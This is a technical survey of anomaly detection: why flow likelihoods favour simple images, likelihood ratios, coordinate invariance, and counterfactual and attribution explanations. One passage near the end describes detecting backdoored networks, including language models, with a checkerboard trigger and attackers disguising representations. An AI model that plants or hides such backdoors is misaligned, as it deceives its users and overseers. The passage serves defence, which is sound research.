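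If predictions are typically off by 0.1, $s$ can be about 10, which adds 2.3 per value to the log-likelihood. If they are off by only 0.01, $s$ can be about 100, which adds 4.6. Over half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the difference comes to about 3,500. So an image gets a high likelihood if its pixels are easy to predict, whatever it shows. Images of house numbers often have large patches of a single colour, where each pixel closely matches its neighbours.

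Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing predicted the masked pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothing. They then made the task harder by having each block predict one half of the picture from the other. The first block predicted poorly, but the later ones reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. They could do this because the first block had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next block had decoded it. A network could not have learned from clothing alone how to work out the top of a digit from the bottom.

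Limiting how much information could pass through the prediction networks made this trick harder. The flow trained on clothing then correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but that flow still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

### Low-level features that all photographs share

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested how much of the likelihood comes from such local detail. For each pixel, they measured the difference from the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood and looked up how common that difference was. They added up the log frequencies to get a crude score that ignores what the image shows. This score's rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83. Likelihoods from small flows limited to 8-by-8 patches correlated even more strongly with Glow's, at above 0.95.

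Another experiment mixed pairs of images, taking the strength of each wave pattern from one image and its position from the other. To people, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the positions.

These low-level regularities are similar in all natural photographs, so flows trained on different photographs rank images by likelihood in nearly the same order. When Glow models were trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and a much broader image collection, the likelihoods from every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.96.

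The network's design contributes to the problem. Glow normally uses convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with layers that connect all the pixels, the model fitted pictures of clothing much less well, needing 4.8 bits per pixel value instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting handwritten digits rose from 15% to 81%.

### Better features and likelihood ratios

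If low-level detail is the problem, one solution is to remove it before fitting the flow. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features from EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. With faces or house numbers as the normal data, the AUROCs were close to 100%. With CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC was 73%, which is much better than with pixels but still not strong. Doorenbos and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector did much better on that pair using a different ImageNet network, so a flexible density model isn't necessarily better than a simple one once the features are good.

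Another solution is to keep the pixels and cancel out what all photographs have in common. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one model on the normal data and a reference model on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures. Their score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)},$$

and a low value indicates an anomaly. A smooth image gets a high likelihood from both models, so its smoothness has much less effect on the ratio.

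The table gives AUROCs in percent for a Glow model of the normal data, with three different references. The PNG column uses the compressed image's file size instead of a trained model. PixelCNN++ is a generative model that isn't a flow, and LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

| Normal data and anomalies | Likelihood alone | PNG | Glow reference | PixelCNN++ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 8.8 | 75.4 | 93.9 | 16.6 |
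| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 69.3 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The reference model works best when it has the same design as the main model, because each design has its own biases and the likelihood ratio cancels only the biases both models share. Even with matching designs, the ratio remained weak at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images differ mainly in what they show.

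### How a well-fitted model can fail

A flow can fit the normal data almost perfectly and still give anomalies higher densities. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from earlier work to explain why. Let $P$ be the normal distribution of images, $Q$ the distribution of anomalies and $P_\theta$ the model. The average log density of normal images minus that of anomalies is

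$$D(Q\Vert P_\theta)-D(P\Vert P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

Here $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. $H$ is the entropy, which is lower for more predictable images. If the anomalies are predictable enough, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is negative enough to make the whole expression negative.

Suppose a model is perfect except that it assigns 1% of its probability to $Q$, the distribution of house-number images. This lowers the average log density of normal images by at most about 0.01, which is negligible when the values are in the thousands. But it also limits $D(Q\Vert P_\theta)$ to at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6. House numbers will therefore have a higher average log density than normal images if their entropy is lower by more than 4.6. Over an image's 3,072 values, that is an average difference of only about 0.0015 per value.

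Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add random noise to each test image before computing its likelihood. The noise is stronger if a pretrained encoder finds no similar image in the training set, which makes unfamiliar images less predictable. This corrected the ordering, but it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the likelihood can reflect only the amount of noise, which the encoder determined, so the detection came from the encoder.

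### A perfect density in different coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that even a detector that knows the true density can't determine from it alone which inputs are anomalous. An invertible but nonlinear change of coordinates can change the ranking of inputs by density, as it can with the Mahalanobis score.

Suppose normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so larger values are more common. Describing each input by $z=x^2$ instead loses no information, but the change-of-variables formula then gives a density of $2x/(2x)=1$ everywhere. With $z=x^4$, the density is $2x/(4x^3)=1/(2x^2)$, which is highest for small inputs.

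| Coordinate | Density at $x=0.2$ | Density at $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags the least dense 20% of normal inputs would flag 0.2 and accept 0.9 in the first coordinate, and do the reverse in the third. In the second, density would not distinguish the two inputs. The share of inputs below 0.2 is 4% in all three cases, so changing coordinates changes the densities but not the probabilities.

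Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any positive score $s(x)$, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal to $s(x)$. In one dimension, the new coordinate only has to grow at the rate $p(x)/s(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the original density. Someone could therefore choose a ranking of inputs first and then find coordinates in which the density produces it.

A flow fixes the overall distribution of $z$, but this doesn't determine where each input lands within it. Suppose points are spread evenly over a square. Rotating a disc inside the square by half a turn, with the rotation fading out towards the disc's edge, can swap two points while keeping the square evenly filled. Le Lan and Dinh use a version of this to swap an inlier and an outlier within a Gaussian of two or more dimensions. Two flows could therefore both map the normal data to exactly Gaussian noise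 but differ in which of two inputs they place near the centre.

Model error still seems a better explanation for the house-number failure than the choice of coordinates. If no CIFAR-10 image could be a picture of a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates, so the failure would have to come from errors in the model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise in the images would make every density positive, but positive densities can still be negligibly small. Their argument matters more where normal and anomalous inputs overlap.

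### Typicality and named attributes

One proposed fix is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. *Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* (2021) gives an example where this makes sense. Suppose the in-distribution images are pure noise, with each pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A completely blank image has the highest density, because zero is the most likely value for each pixel, but random sampling would almost never produce it. With 3,072 values per image, nearly all the noise images lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ from the blank one.

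A typicality test catches the blank image by checking whether an input's log density is close to the average for normal data:

$$\bigl|\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]\bigr|\le\epsilon.$$

But the typicality test still uses densities, so it also depends on the coordinates. With $z=x^2$ in the earlier example, every input has exactly the average log density and passes. Le Lan and Dinh's other constructions can also make the test accept outliers and flag inliers. More practically, Kirichenko and colleagues note that the test can't detect anomalies whose likelihoods are distributed like those of normal data.

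Coordinates that stand for named attributes don't solve the problem either, because we can express the same attribute on different scales. Suppose the fuel consumption of normal cars is spread evenly between 4 and 20 litres per 100 km, so all the cars have the same density. In kilometres per litre, the same cars range from 5 to 25, and the density falls from 0.25 for the least economical car to 0.01 for the most economical. A density detector would now flag the economical cars. Both scales have a clear meaning, so knowing what a coordinate stands for doesn't tell us which scale to use.

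### What a likelihood ratio assumes

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor. For example, the ratio of the density $2x$ to a background that is uniform in $x$ is 0.4 at $x = 0.2$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$. In the coordinate $x^4$, the background densities at these points become 31.25 and about 0.34, but the ratios do not change.

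*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing coordinates can make density-based detection fail in particle physics, where researchers look for rare signals among ordinary collisions. In a toy example with two measurements, the background had a mean of 0 and the signal a mean of 1. A flow and an autoencoder both detected the signal reasonably well. Both failed after a change of coordinates that made the background uniform, and after another change they systematically rejected the signal. A classifier that estimated a likelihood ratio did equally well in all three versions, but it needed a dataset in which 10% of the examples were signals. The choice of coordinates had a smaller but not negligible effect on realistic collision data.

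Without examples of anomalies, we have to guess how they are distributed and use that guess as the background. Scoring by density alone makes the guess implicitly, because it ranks inputs the same way as a density ratio whose background is uniform in the chosen coordinates. For example, flagging cars whose fuel consumption has low density in litres per 100 km implicitly assumes that anomalous cars are spread evenly on that scale.

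### The dispute over invariance

Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should give the same result after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They reason that coordinates only describe an object, and whether the object is anomalous shouldn't depend on the description. An ideal classifier already has this property.

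According to appliedAI, a German AI organisation, the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because its reviewers disagreed with this principle. The journal *Entropy* later published it. In its review, appliedAI agrees with the ICLR reviewers and gives an example to show that the principle is too strict.

Suppose scientists know that the states of some particles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where they are half as dense. They want to find that interval, but they can only compare two particles at a time and see which has the higher state. So for each particle, they record the fraction of the others with a lower state. Those fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 wherever the interval is, so the scientists can't use them to find it.

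A detector that follows the principle must give equivalent answers for the fractions and the states. It would therefore miss the interval even if the scientists could measure the states directly and see the gap in a plot. With a single measurement, such a detector can only flag percentiles chosen in advance, such as the top 5%, whatever the data look like.

The example is a convincing argument against requiring detectors that learn only from normal data to follow the principle. Equal distances between states are comparable in the direct measurement but not in the fractions, and a useful detector should use this information. Classifiers can do without it because they have labels that indicate which inputs belong together.

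But the reply helps only if the coordinates reflect relevant knowledge, as petal lengths in centimetres do. Pixel values depend on how engineers designed the camera and processed the image, and learned features depend on a training objective that usually had nothing to do with anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state their assumptions, but don't conclude that densities are useless. appliedAI lists the assumptions that would justify flagging low densities: anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not concentrated in one place.

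### Using a flow without its likelihood

A flow may still be useful as an encoder. *Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models* summarises each image with two or three numbers based on the flow's encoder and the image's compressed file size. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, then scores the image by how similar these numbers are to those of the training set. The method performed competitively with other detectors for pretrained generative models. It also avoids computing the volume term in the change-of-variables formula, which takes a lot of computation for flows made of residual blocks.

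*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) instead applies goodness-of-fit tests in the latent space, where in-distribution inputs should look like random noise. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave a digit to a flow trained on clothing, the digit's outline was still visible in $z$. The outline means that neighbouring entries of $z$ are related, which a test for independent noise could detect even if the likelihood is high.

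For speech, Cao and colleagues examined the path along which a continuous flow moves an input towards noise. Measures based on the velocity along this path detected mispronunciations better than likelihood did.

### Anomalies that are easier to reconstruct

Diffusion models offer another way to avoid likelihoods. They learn to remove noise from normal images, so a natural anomaly score is the model's error in restoring a test image after noise is added. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this error can be lower for anomalies than for normal images, even with an ideal denoiser.

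Suppose every normal input is either −1 or 1, equally often, and every anomaly is 0. The ideal denoiser outputs the average of the two normal values, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, it usually hides which value was the original, so the denoiser outputs something near zero. The average squared error is about 0.80 for normal inputs and 0.17 for anomalies. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the denoiser's output for a normal input is usually close to the right value. The error is then about 0.07 for normal inputs and 0.6 for anomalies, so anomalies have the larger error, as expected.

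The average error for anomalies minus the average error for normal inputs is the sum of two parts. The first is how much harder anomalies are to denoise than normal inputs when each has its own ideal denoiser, and it is negative if anomalies are easier. The second is the extra error from using the denoiser for normal inputs on anomalies, which is never negative. Javid and colleagues estimated both parts for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the anomalies. House numbers were so much easier to denoise that the extra error offset only 18% to 51% of the difference.

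The inversion affects this plain squared error but not every score based on reconstruction. DDPM-OOD, an earlier method that also scores reconstructions, had an AUROC of 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and images of house numbers as the anomalies.

DUO adds a second signal that measures how strongly the denoiser's intermediate features respond to small changes in the input. In the toy example, an input near zero could have come from either normal value, so a small change shifts the denoiser's estimate a lot. The combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.897 across 12 dataset pairs, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method and 0.701 for a typicality test. It reached 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but only 0.544, barely better than chance, with CIFAR-100 as normal and celebrity faces as anomalies.

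## Whether an inverse explains an anomaly

A flow can turn a point in its representation space back into an input, so it might help to explain anomalies even if its densities are a poor way to detect them. The argument for using an inverse in this way has four steps:

1. A detector flags an input because its representation $z$ is unusual.
2. The axes of $z$ have no names, so nobody can read the reason off $z$.
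3. An inverse gives the input that corresponds to each $z$.
4. So if we move $z$ to a normal point $z^*$ and decode it, the result shows what would have to change for the detector to accept the input.

The decoded result is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that the detector would accept as normal. For a flagged photograph of a dog with green fur, the ideal counterfactual is the same dog with brown fur, and comparing the two shows that the colour was the problem.

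### Tracing a score back to the input

The lack of names for the axes matters less than the argument suggests, because we can ask how the score depends on each pixel or table column without interpreting $z$. The encoder computes $z$ from $x$ and the detector computes its score from $z$, so the score $s(E(x))$ is a function of the input.

The simplest way is to take the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For a Mahalanobis score with a single mean $\mu$, the chain rule gives

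$$\nabla_x s = 2\,J^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the encoder at $x$. The formula uses the transpose of $J$, which always exists, and not its inverse. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, traced anomaly scores for photographs of birds back to individual pixels through a frozen ResNet-18, which has no inverse. The gradients were strong and concentrated on the anomalous birds, and weak on a normal one.

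Relevance propagation also works backwards through the network. It divides the score among the last layer's features, then divides each feature's share among the features of the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, mention one such method, DTD, among existing explainers for detectors that measure distance from a centre in feature space. In their own detector, the last layer's weights determine the centre, and they present this as a form of interpretability. But the weights only give the centre's position on feature axes that are still unlabelled.

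Shapley values, which come from game theory, attribute the score to the parts of the input. Each part's share is the average change in the score when its actual value replaces a reference value, over all the orders in which the parts could be replaced. This requires only the ability to compute the score, though an exact calculation for $d$ parts generally involves $2^d$ combinations of actual and reference values.

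### What decoding adds

Inverting $z$ returns the original $x$. We learn something new only by inverting a different point $z^*$, so the explanation depends on how we choose $z^*$.

An encoder may not map any input to $z^*$, because its outputs may occupy only a tiny part of the representation space. For example, a language model has only finitely many possible prompts up to its maximum length, so a point halfway between the states of two prompts usually has no prompt for SIPIT to recover. Image flows are typically designed so that every point decodes to an image, but the image may not look realistic, and numerical errors can ruin the inverse far from the training data.

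A learned decoder fills in whatever the encoder discarded, so it may change the picture even if we don't move $z$, and someone could mistake these changes for part of the explanation.

An exact inverse can also exaggerate differences in attributes that hardly affect the score. Suppose an encoder computes $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=x_2/100$, and the score is the squared Euclidean distance from a normal point. If $z$ differs from that point by 1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second, the score is 1.01, and $x_2$ accounts for only 1% of it. But decoding the normal point changes $x_1$ by 1 and $x_2$ by 10, so the change in $x_2$ would be more visible.

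A natural choice for $z^*$ is the closest point that the detector accepts, but which point is closest depends on the distance metric and the coordinates. The problem is worse for flows, because Le Lan and Dinh's constructions imply that two flows that fit the normal data equally well could produce different counterfactuals for the same input.

### Two readings that disagree

The problem of choosing a counterfactual remains even without an encoder. Suppose two thermometers in the same room have readings with a correlation of 0.9, and we standardise each so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One day the readings are $(2,-2)$. Each is only mildly unusual, since about 5% of normal readings are at least that far from the mean. But the thermometers usually agree, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is large:

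$$\frac{x_1^2-2(0.9)x_1x_2+x_2^2}{1-0.9^2}=\frac{4+7.2+4}{0.19}=80.$$

If the readings follow a joint bell curve, only 2.5% of normal pairs would exceed 7.4, which is a common threshold.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, prove that with the mean as the reference, the Shapley share of reading $j$ is

$$\phi_j=(x_j-\mu_j)\,\bigl[\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\bigr]_j.$$

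This avoids the $2^d$ combinations, because we already compute these terms when we calculate the distance. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the formula to data in which each measurement is a whole curve.

For the thermometers, $\Sigma^{-1}x$ is $(20,-20)$, so each reading's share of the score is 40. The equal split is fair because the two readings play the same role, but it doesn't show which thermometer is wrong. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also define a pairwise version, which is more informative here. It assigns about 2.1 to each reading alone and 75.8 to the combination, so nearly all of the score comes from the disagreement between the two.

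As Mayrhofer and Filzmoser point out, the shares don't tell us what value a reading should have had. A counterfactual does, but there are several to choose from:

| Change | New readings | Squared distance | How far the input moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the second reading to its expected value | (2, 1.8) | 4 | 3.8 |
| Set the first reading to its expected value | (−1.8, −2) | 4 | 3.8 |
| Move to the nearest accepted point | (0.61, −0.61) | 7.4 | 2.0 |
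| Set both readings to the mean | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.8 |

The first two options are equally good if we want to change as few readings as possible. The smallest Euclidean change alters both readings and still leaves one thermometer above average and the other below.

Invertibility doesn't help us choose between these options, because the representation here is the input itself and so is already perfectly invertible. To identify the faulty thermometer, we need more information about the room. Suppose a third thermometer, whose correlation with each of the others is also 0.9, reads 1.9. The squared distance for all three readings is about 104. Replacing only the second reading with its expected value given the other two lowers the distance to 4, while doing the same for only the first lowers it to 76, and for only the third to 80, so the second thermometer is probably the faulty one.

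Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference that replaces a missing reading. If the two original thermometers read $(3,0)$, the squared distance is 47.4. With the mean as the reference, the first reading gets all of it, because the second is already at its mean. If we replace a missing reading with its expected value given the other reading, the shares are 28.2 and 19.2. The second reading now gets a share because it should have been high too. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prefer the mean because it requires less computation. They also say that replacing a reading with its mean is equivalent to leaving it out, but this is true only if that reading is uncorrelated with the remaining ones. For $(2,-2)$, setting the second reading to its mean gives a squared distance of 21, and leaving it out gives 4.

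### Directions as explanations

In the thermometer example, a good explanation is that the readings differ too much. Their difference is a direction in the input space, and some detectors use such directions to explain why they flagged an input.

Diop's detector for tables, WAND, projects the data onto many random directions and onto each column's own axis. It measures how far each input lies from the median along each direction, relative to the typical spread. A witness is a direction along which an input lies far outside the rest. The input $(2,-2)$ is two standard deviations from the centre along either thermometer's own axis, but 8.9 along the direction $(1,-1)$. To divide the anomaly among columns, WAND multiplies the size of each column's weight in the witness by that column's deviation from its median. The two readings again get equal shares, and the signs of the deviations show that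 one is high and the other low.

WAND doesn't need an inverse, and its explanations reuse numbers it already computed for the score. In Diop's tests, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling, needed about 9,700 extra evaluations of the detector for each explanation. When Diop created artificial anomalies that broke correlations, WAND detected them with an AUROC of 0.91. ECOD, which examines each column separately and so can't detect or explain a broken relationship between columns, scored 0.53. However, sampling random directions is less likely to find a witness as the number of columns grows, so Diop's guarantee is most useful for tables with few or moderately many columns.

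*uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs that break the usual relationships between the entries of a learned representation. The encoder is linear, $z=Wx+b$. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, predicts each entry of $z$ from the others. The anomaly score is the average squared prediction error, with each error divided by its expected variance. To explain a flag, the method traces the unusual entries of $z$ back to the original columns.

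One of their datasets describes trees with five measurements from satellite or aerial images, and the anomalies are diseased trees. The method's AUROC was 97.5%, while most other detectors scored below 75%. The AUROC fell to 47% when TabPFN predicted the original measurements from one another, without the encoder. Since the encoder only turns five numbers into five other numbers, it can't have added information, so the improvement must come from the new coordinates. For the most anomalous trees, the largest contributions usually came from near-infrared reflectance and variation in overall brightness.

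Lu and colleagues attribute these explanations to the encoder's linearity. The explanations don't require an inverse, and the encoder has none for tables with more than 100 columns, because it reduces the input to 100 features. The method has a decoder, but it's there to stop the encoder from discarding information during training.

An inverse can still change which columns we trace an unusual feature back to. Suppose $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_2$, and only $z_1$ is unusual. Using the encoder's weights, we would attribute the anomaly equally to both columns. Using the inverse, we would attribute it only to $x_1$, because a change in $x_2$ would have altered $z_2$ as well. Neither approach fully explains a prediction error, though, because, as with the thermometers, the error may come from either the predicted entry or the entries that TabPFN used to predict it.

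### Attributes the encoder discarded

The best argument for invertibility is that an injective encoder keeps all the information in the input, so a faithful explanation of the score could in principle cite any attribute. If an encoder discards colour, colour can't have affected the score, and an explanation that cites it would be wrong about the detector, even if colour is the only unusual thing about the input.

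This argument supports keeping information, but it doesn't show that we need to decode anything. We can test whether an encoder registers colour by recolouring the image and checking whether the features change. Even an injective encoder may keep the attribute that matters, such as a single digit of an account number in a long prompt, in a form that has almost no effect on the score.

An invertible component can't recover information that an encoder has discarded. In *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for ten types of galaxy. An ordinary encoder compresses the image, and a flow then maps part of the compressed vector to a space where each type forms a cluster. To show what would make a galaxy count as another type, they move its point across the boundary between two clusters, run the flow backwards and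 pass the result to a learned decoder. The flow has an exact inverse but the encoder does not, so the decoder can only approximate the original image.

The counterfactuals worked well for coarse features. For example, the galaxy became longer when the target type changed from round to cigar-shaped. But the counterfactuals for different types of spiral galaxy looked nearly identical. Cao and colleagues explain that the encoder had gradually removed fine structures such as spiral arms, so the flow and the decoder had no information about them. The study used a classifier, but the same would happen with an anomaly detector that used these features.

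*CeFlow* (2023) relies more directly on an inverse. It trains a flow on tabular data and uses the average latent vector of each class to construct a counterfactual for the class the user wants. This avoids the information loss in an image encoder, though one still has to choose where in the latent space to move.

### Counterfactuals without an inverse

We can also search for a counterfactual directly among inputs. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) starts from the flagged input $x$ and uses gradient descent to find an $x'$ that minimises

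$$\text{cost}(x')+\lambda\,d(x,x').$$

The first term is low when the detector accepts $x'$, the second penalises changes to the input, and $\lambda$ balances the two. This method needs a differentiable detector but no inverse. It also measures the change in the input, whose units may have a meaning, rather than in $z$.

The search may find a change that fools the detector without making the input more normal. Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) note in *TIE* that unconstrained searches for inputs that produce a chosen output often find adversarial artefacts, patterns that affect the network but mean nothing to a person. Decoding doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a detector can also be wrong about the decoded input.

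In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues train a generator, separate from the detector, to edit flagged images. The training objective rewards edits that lower the anomaly score, leave most of the image unchanged and look realistic. It also requires the generator to produce several distinguishable versions, because an input can be anomalous in more than one way. The generator works from the original image, so the method doesn't require inverting the detector's encoder.

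In one test, an image counted as normal if the digit was red or was a one. The generator made a green seven normal in two ways, by turning it red and by turning it into a one. A heatmap from another method, FCDD, highlighted the seven's horizontal bar but did not indicate that the colour was wrong. Heatmaps show where an anomaly is, so they help little when the problem is a property of the whole object, such as its colour.

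Requiring the versions to be distinguishable can also cause changes that explain nothing. When ships were the normal class, the generator distinguished its versions mainly by changing the background, although the colour of the water usually didn't matter to the detector. Someone who saw only one version might think the colour mattered.

Liznerski and colleagues also checked whether the detectors scored the edited images as normal. The AUROC between edited and normal images, ideally 50%, was close to that for CIFAR-10 but between 72% and 82% for plain handwritten digits, so many of the digit edits were not counterfactuals. The edited images also varied in realism. For one detector, the edited CIFAR-10 images were two and a half to three times as far from normal images as the original anomalies were, by a standard measure of image quality.

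Showing real images is a simpler way to avoid unrealistic ones. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, score an input by how far its features would have to move before the classifier chose another class. They average this distance over all other classes, then divide it by the features' distance from the training mean. A small result indicates an anomaly. To explain the score, they look up the training images with the closest features, both in the predicted class and in other classes.

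In their example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The closest training images included 3s that didn't look much like the input, and some 2s were even closer. The user can see from this that the network has confused an unfamiliar shape with familiar ones, but still has to work out which strokes are responsible. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they support the explanations only with case studies.

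Their results also depend a lot on how they search for counterfactuals. One method uses the closest training example from another class, and the other starts from the input and copies over individual features from such an example. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the first method accepted 13.8% of anomalies and the second accepted 22.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the second method did better, accepting 25.8% of anomalies while the first accepted 29.5%. If the choice of $z^*$ affects detection this much, it probably affects explanations too.

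### Explaining the detector or the input

An explanation can be completely faithful to a detector and still describe the input badly. Dietterich and Guyer's finding that image 838 lacked familiar features is an example. If a detector flags a scan because of noise from a new machine, a faithful explanation should cite the noise, even if the patient also has a tumour that the detector missed.

This kind of explanation can help find faults in a detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal digits from anomalies, using only blue anomalies. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained with a broad set of outside images as anomalies. The counterfactuals for a blue zero looked roughly normal, but those for a cyan five or a yellow eight did not. This suggested that the classifier had learned to flag blue rather than learning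 what the normal digits had in common. Counterfactuals that turned every digit red or into a one would have looked better and described the anomalies better, but they would have hidden this fault.

An analyst who wants to know what is wrong with a patient or a machine needs a detector that responds to the real problem. Inverting the encoder can't provide this, because a decoded counterfactual shows only what would make the detector classify the input as normal. In the same study, a Deep SVDD detector was barely better than chance on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 55%, and its counterfactuals tended to reproduce the anomalies. This isn't surprising, because most anomalies need little change if the detector already classifies them as normal.

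### Explanations that do not name an attribute

Some researchers use "inversion" to mean something other than recovering an input. Suhail and colleagues use "network inversion" to mean training a generator to produce images that a classifier will assign to a chosen class. Their method, TIE, also gives the classifier a "garbage" class, which at first contains only random noise. After each round of training, TIE adds to this class any generated images whose classification is too uncertain, then retrains the classifier.

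This made the classifier much better at rejecting unfamiliar images. A network trained on handwritten digits put 89.5% of clothing images in the garbage class, compared with 23.4% when that class contained only the original noise. The generated images gradually came to resemble typical members of each class, so they show what the network has learned about how each class looks. But they are not reconstructions of a flagged image, and we can't learn from a typical 3 why the detector rejected a particular photograph of a shoe.

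Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid representations altogether in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They aim to detect when a network produces an output for an abnormal reason, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoored network might label any picture with a small checkerboard pattern as an airplane. Attackers can design such inputs so that their internal representations look normal. The four-step argument for inversion then fails at the start, because the detector has no unusual $z$ to flag.

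Their method tests whether examples the user trusts can account for the output. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the loss changes on the test input and on each trusted example. If the network labels a picture as an airplane because of its wings, changes that weaken its response to wings should also affect the trusted airplanes, so the losses will rise and fall together. If the label comes from the checkerboard, the losses should be less closely related, and the method flags the input.

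The method needs a differentiable network and a small set of trusted examples, but no inverse. For several types of backdoor in language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98, even when the attacker had disguised the representations. In an image network, the correlations between inputs also separated backdoored, adversarial and OOD images into distinct groups. An analyst could use these groups to infer that two flagged inputs are anomalous for the same kind of reason, but would still have to examine the images to discover that the reason was a checkerboard.

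## Representations built from named attributes

An attribute is a property of the input that a person can name, such as containing a checkerboard. If each coordinate of $z$ stood for one attribute, an analyst could see which attribute caused a flag by finding the coordinate with an unusual value, as with petal length in the iris data.

Invertibility doesn't guarantee that each coordinate corresponds to a single attribute. If $a$ is an object's size and $b$ its brightness, we can recover both from $a+b$ and $a-b$, but each of these numbers mixes the two attributes. A list of attributes such as hair colour, age and the presence of glasses is easy to read, but many different photographs share the same values, so we can't recover a particular photograph from the list.

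*A Study of Representational Properties of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (Das, Palla and colleagues, 2022) compared four models trained on healthy brain scans. Only Glow, the invertible one, had representations that clearly separated healthy scans from abnormal ones. But its latent entries corresponded to horizontal strips of the image rather than to parts of the brain. Changing entries 6,500 to 7,000 of the 16,384 affected rows 75 to 95 of the image, and changing entries up to 8,000 extended the effect to row 125.

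### Disentanglement

A representation is disentangled if changing one attribute of the input changes only one coordinate, or one known group of coordinates. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but many have tried to learn such representations from unlabelled data. They typically train an autoencoder and push the coordinates of its code to be statistically independent, hoping that each will represent one attribute.

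Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions about the model and the data. Suppose that size $a$ and brightness $b$ are independent, that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that together they determine the image. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

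$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new factors $u$ and $v$ are also independent and have the same bell curves. A program that converts $u$ and $v$ back to $a$ and $b$ before drawing would produce the same images equally often. We therefore cannot tell from the images which pair is "real", even though changing only the size changes both $u$ and $v$.

Rotating the size and brightness axes doesn't change distances from the mean, so a detector that used those distances would do equally well with the original or rotated coordinates. But only size and brightness would explain why an input was flagged.

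The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, including non-Gaussian ones. For any such factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave their distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

In practice, the right assumptions about real images might still single out the attributes people care about. To test whether existing methods make such assumptions, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets with known attributes. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels, so the knowledge of which attributes matter has to come from another source, such as labels.

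### Separating named concepts from lost information

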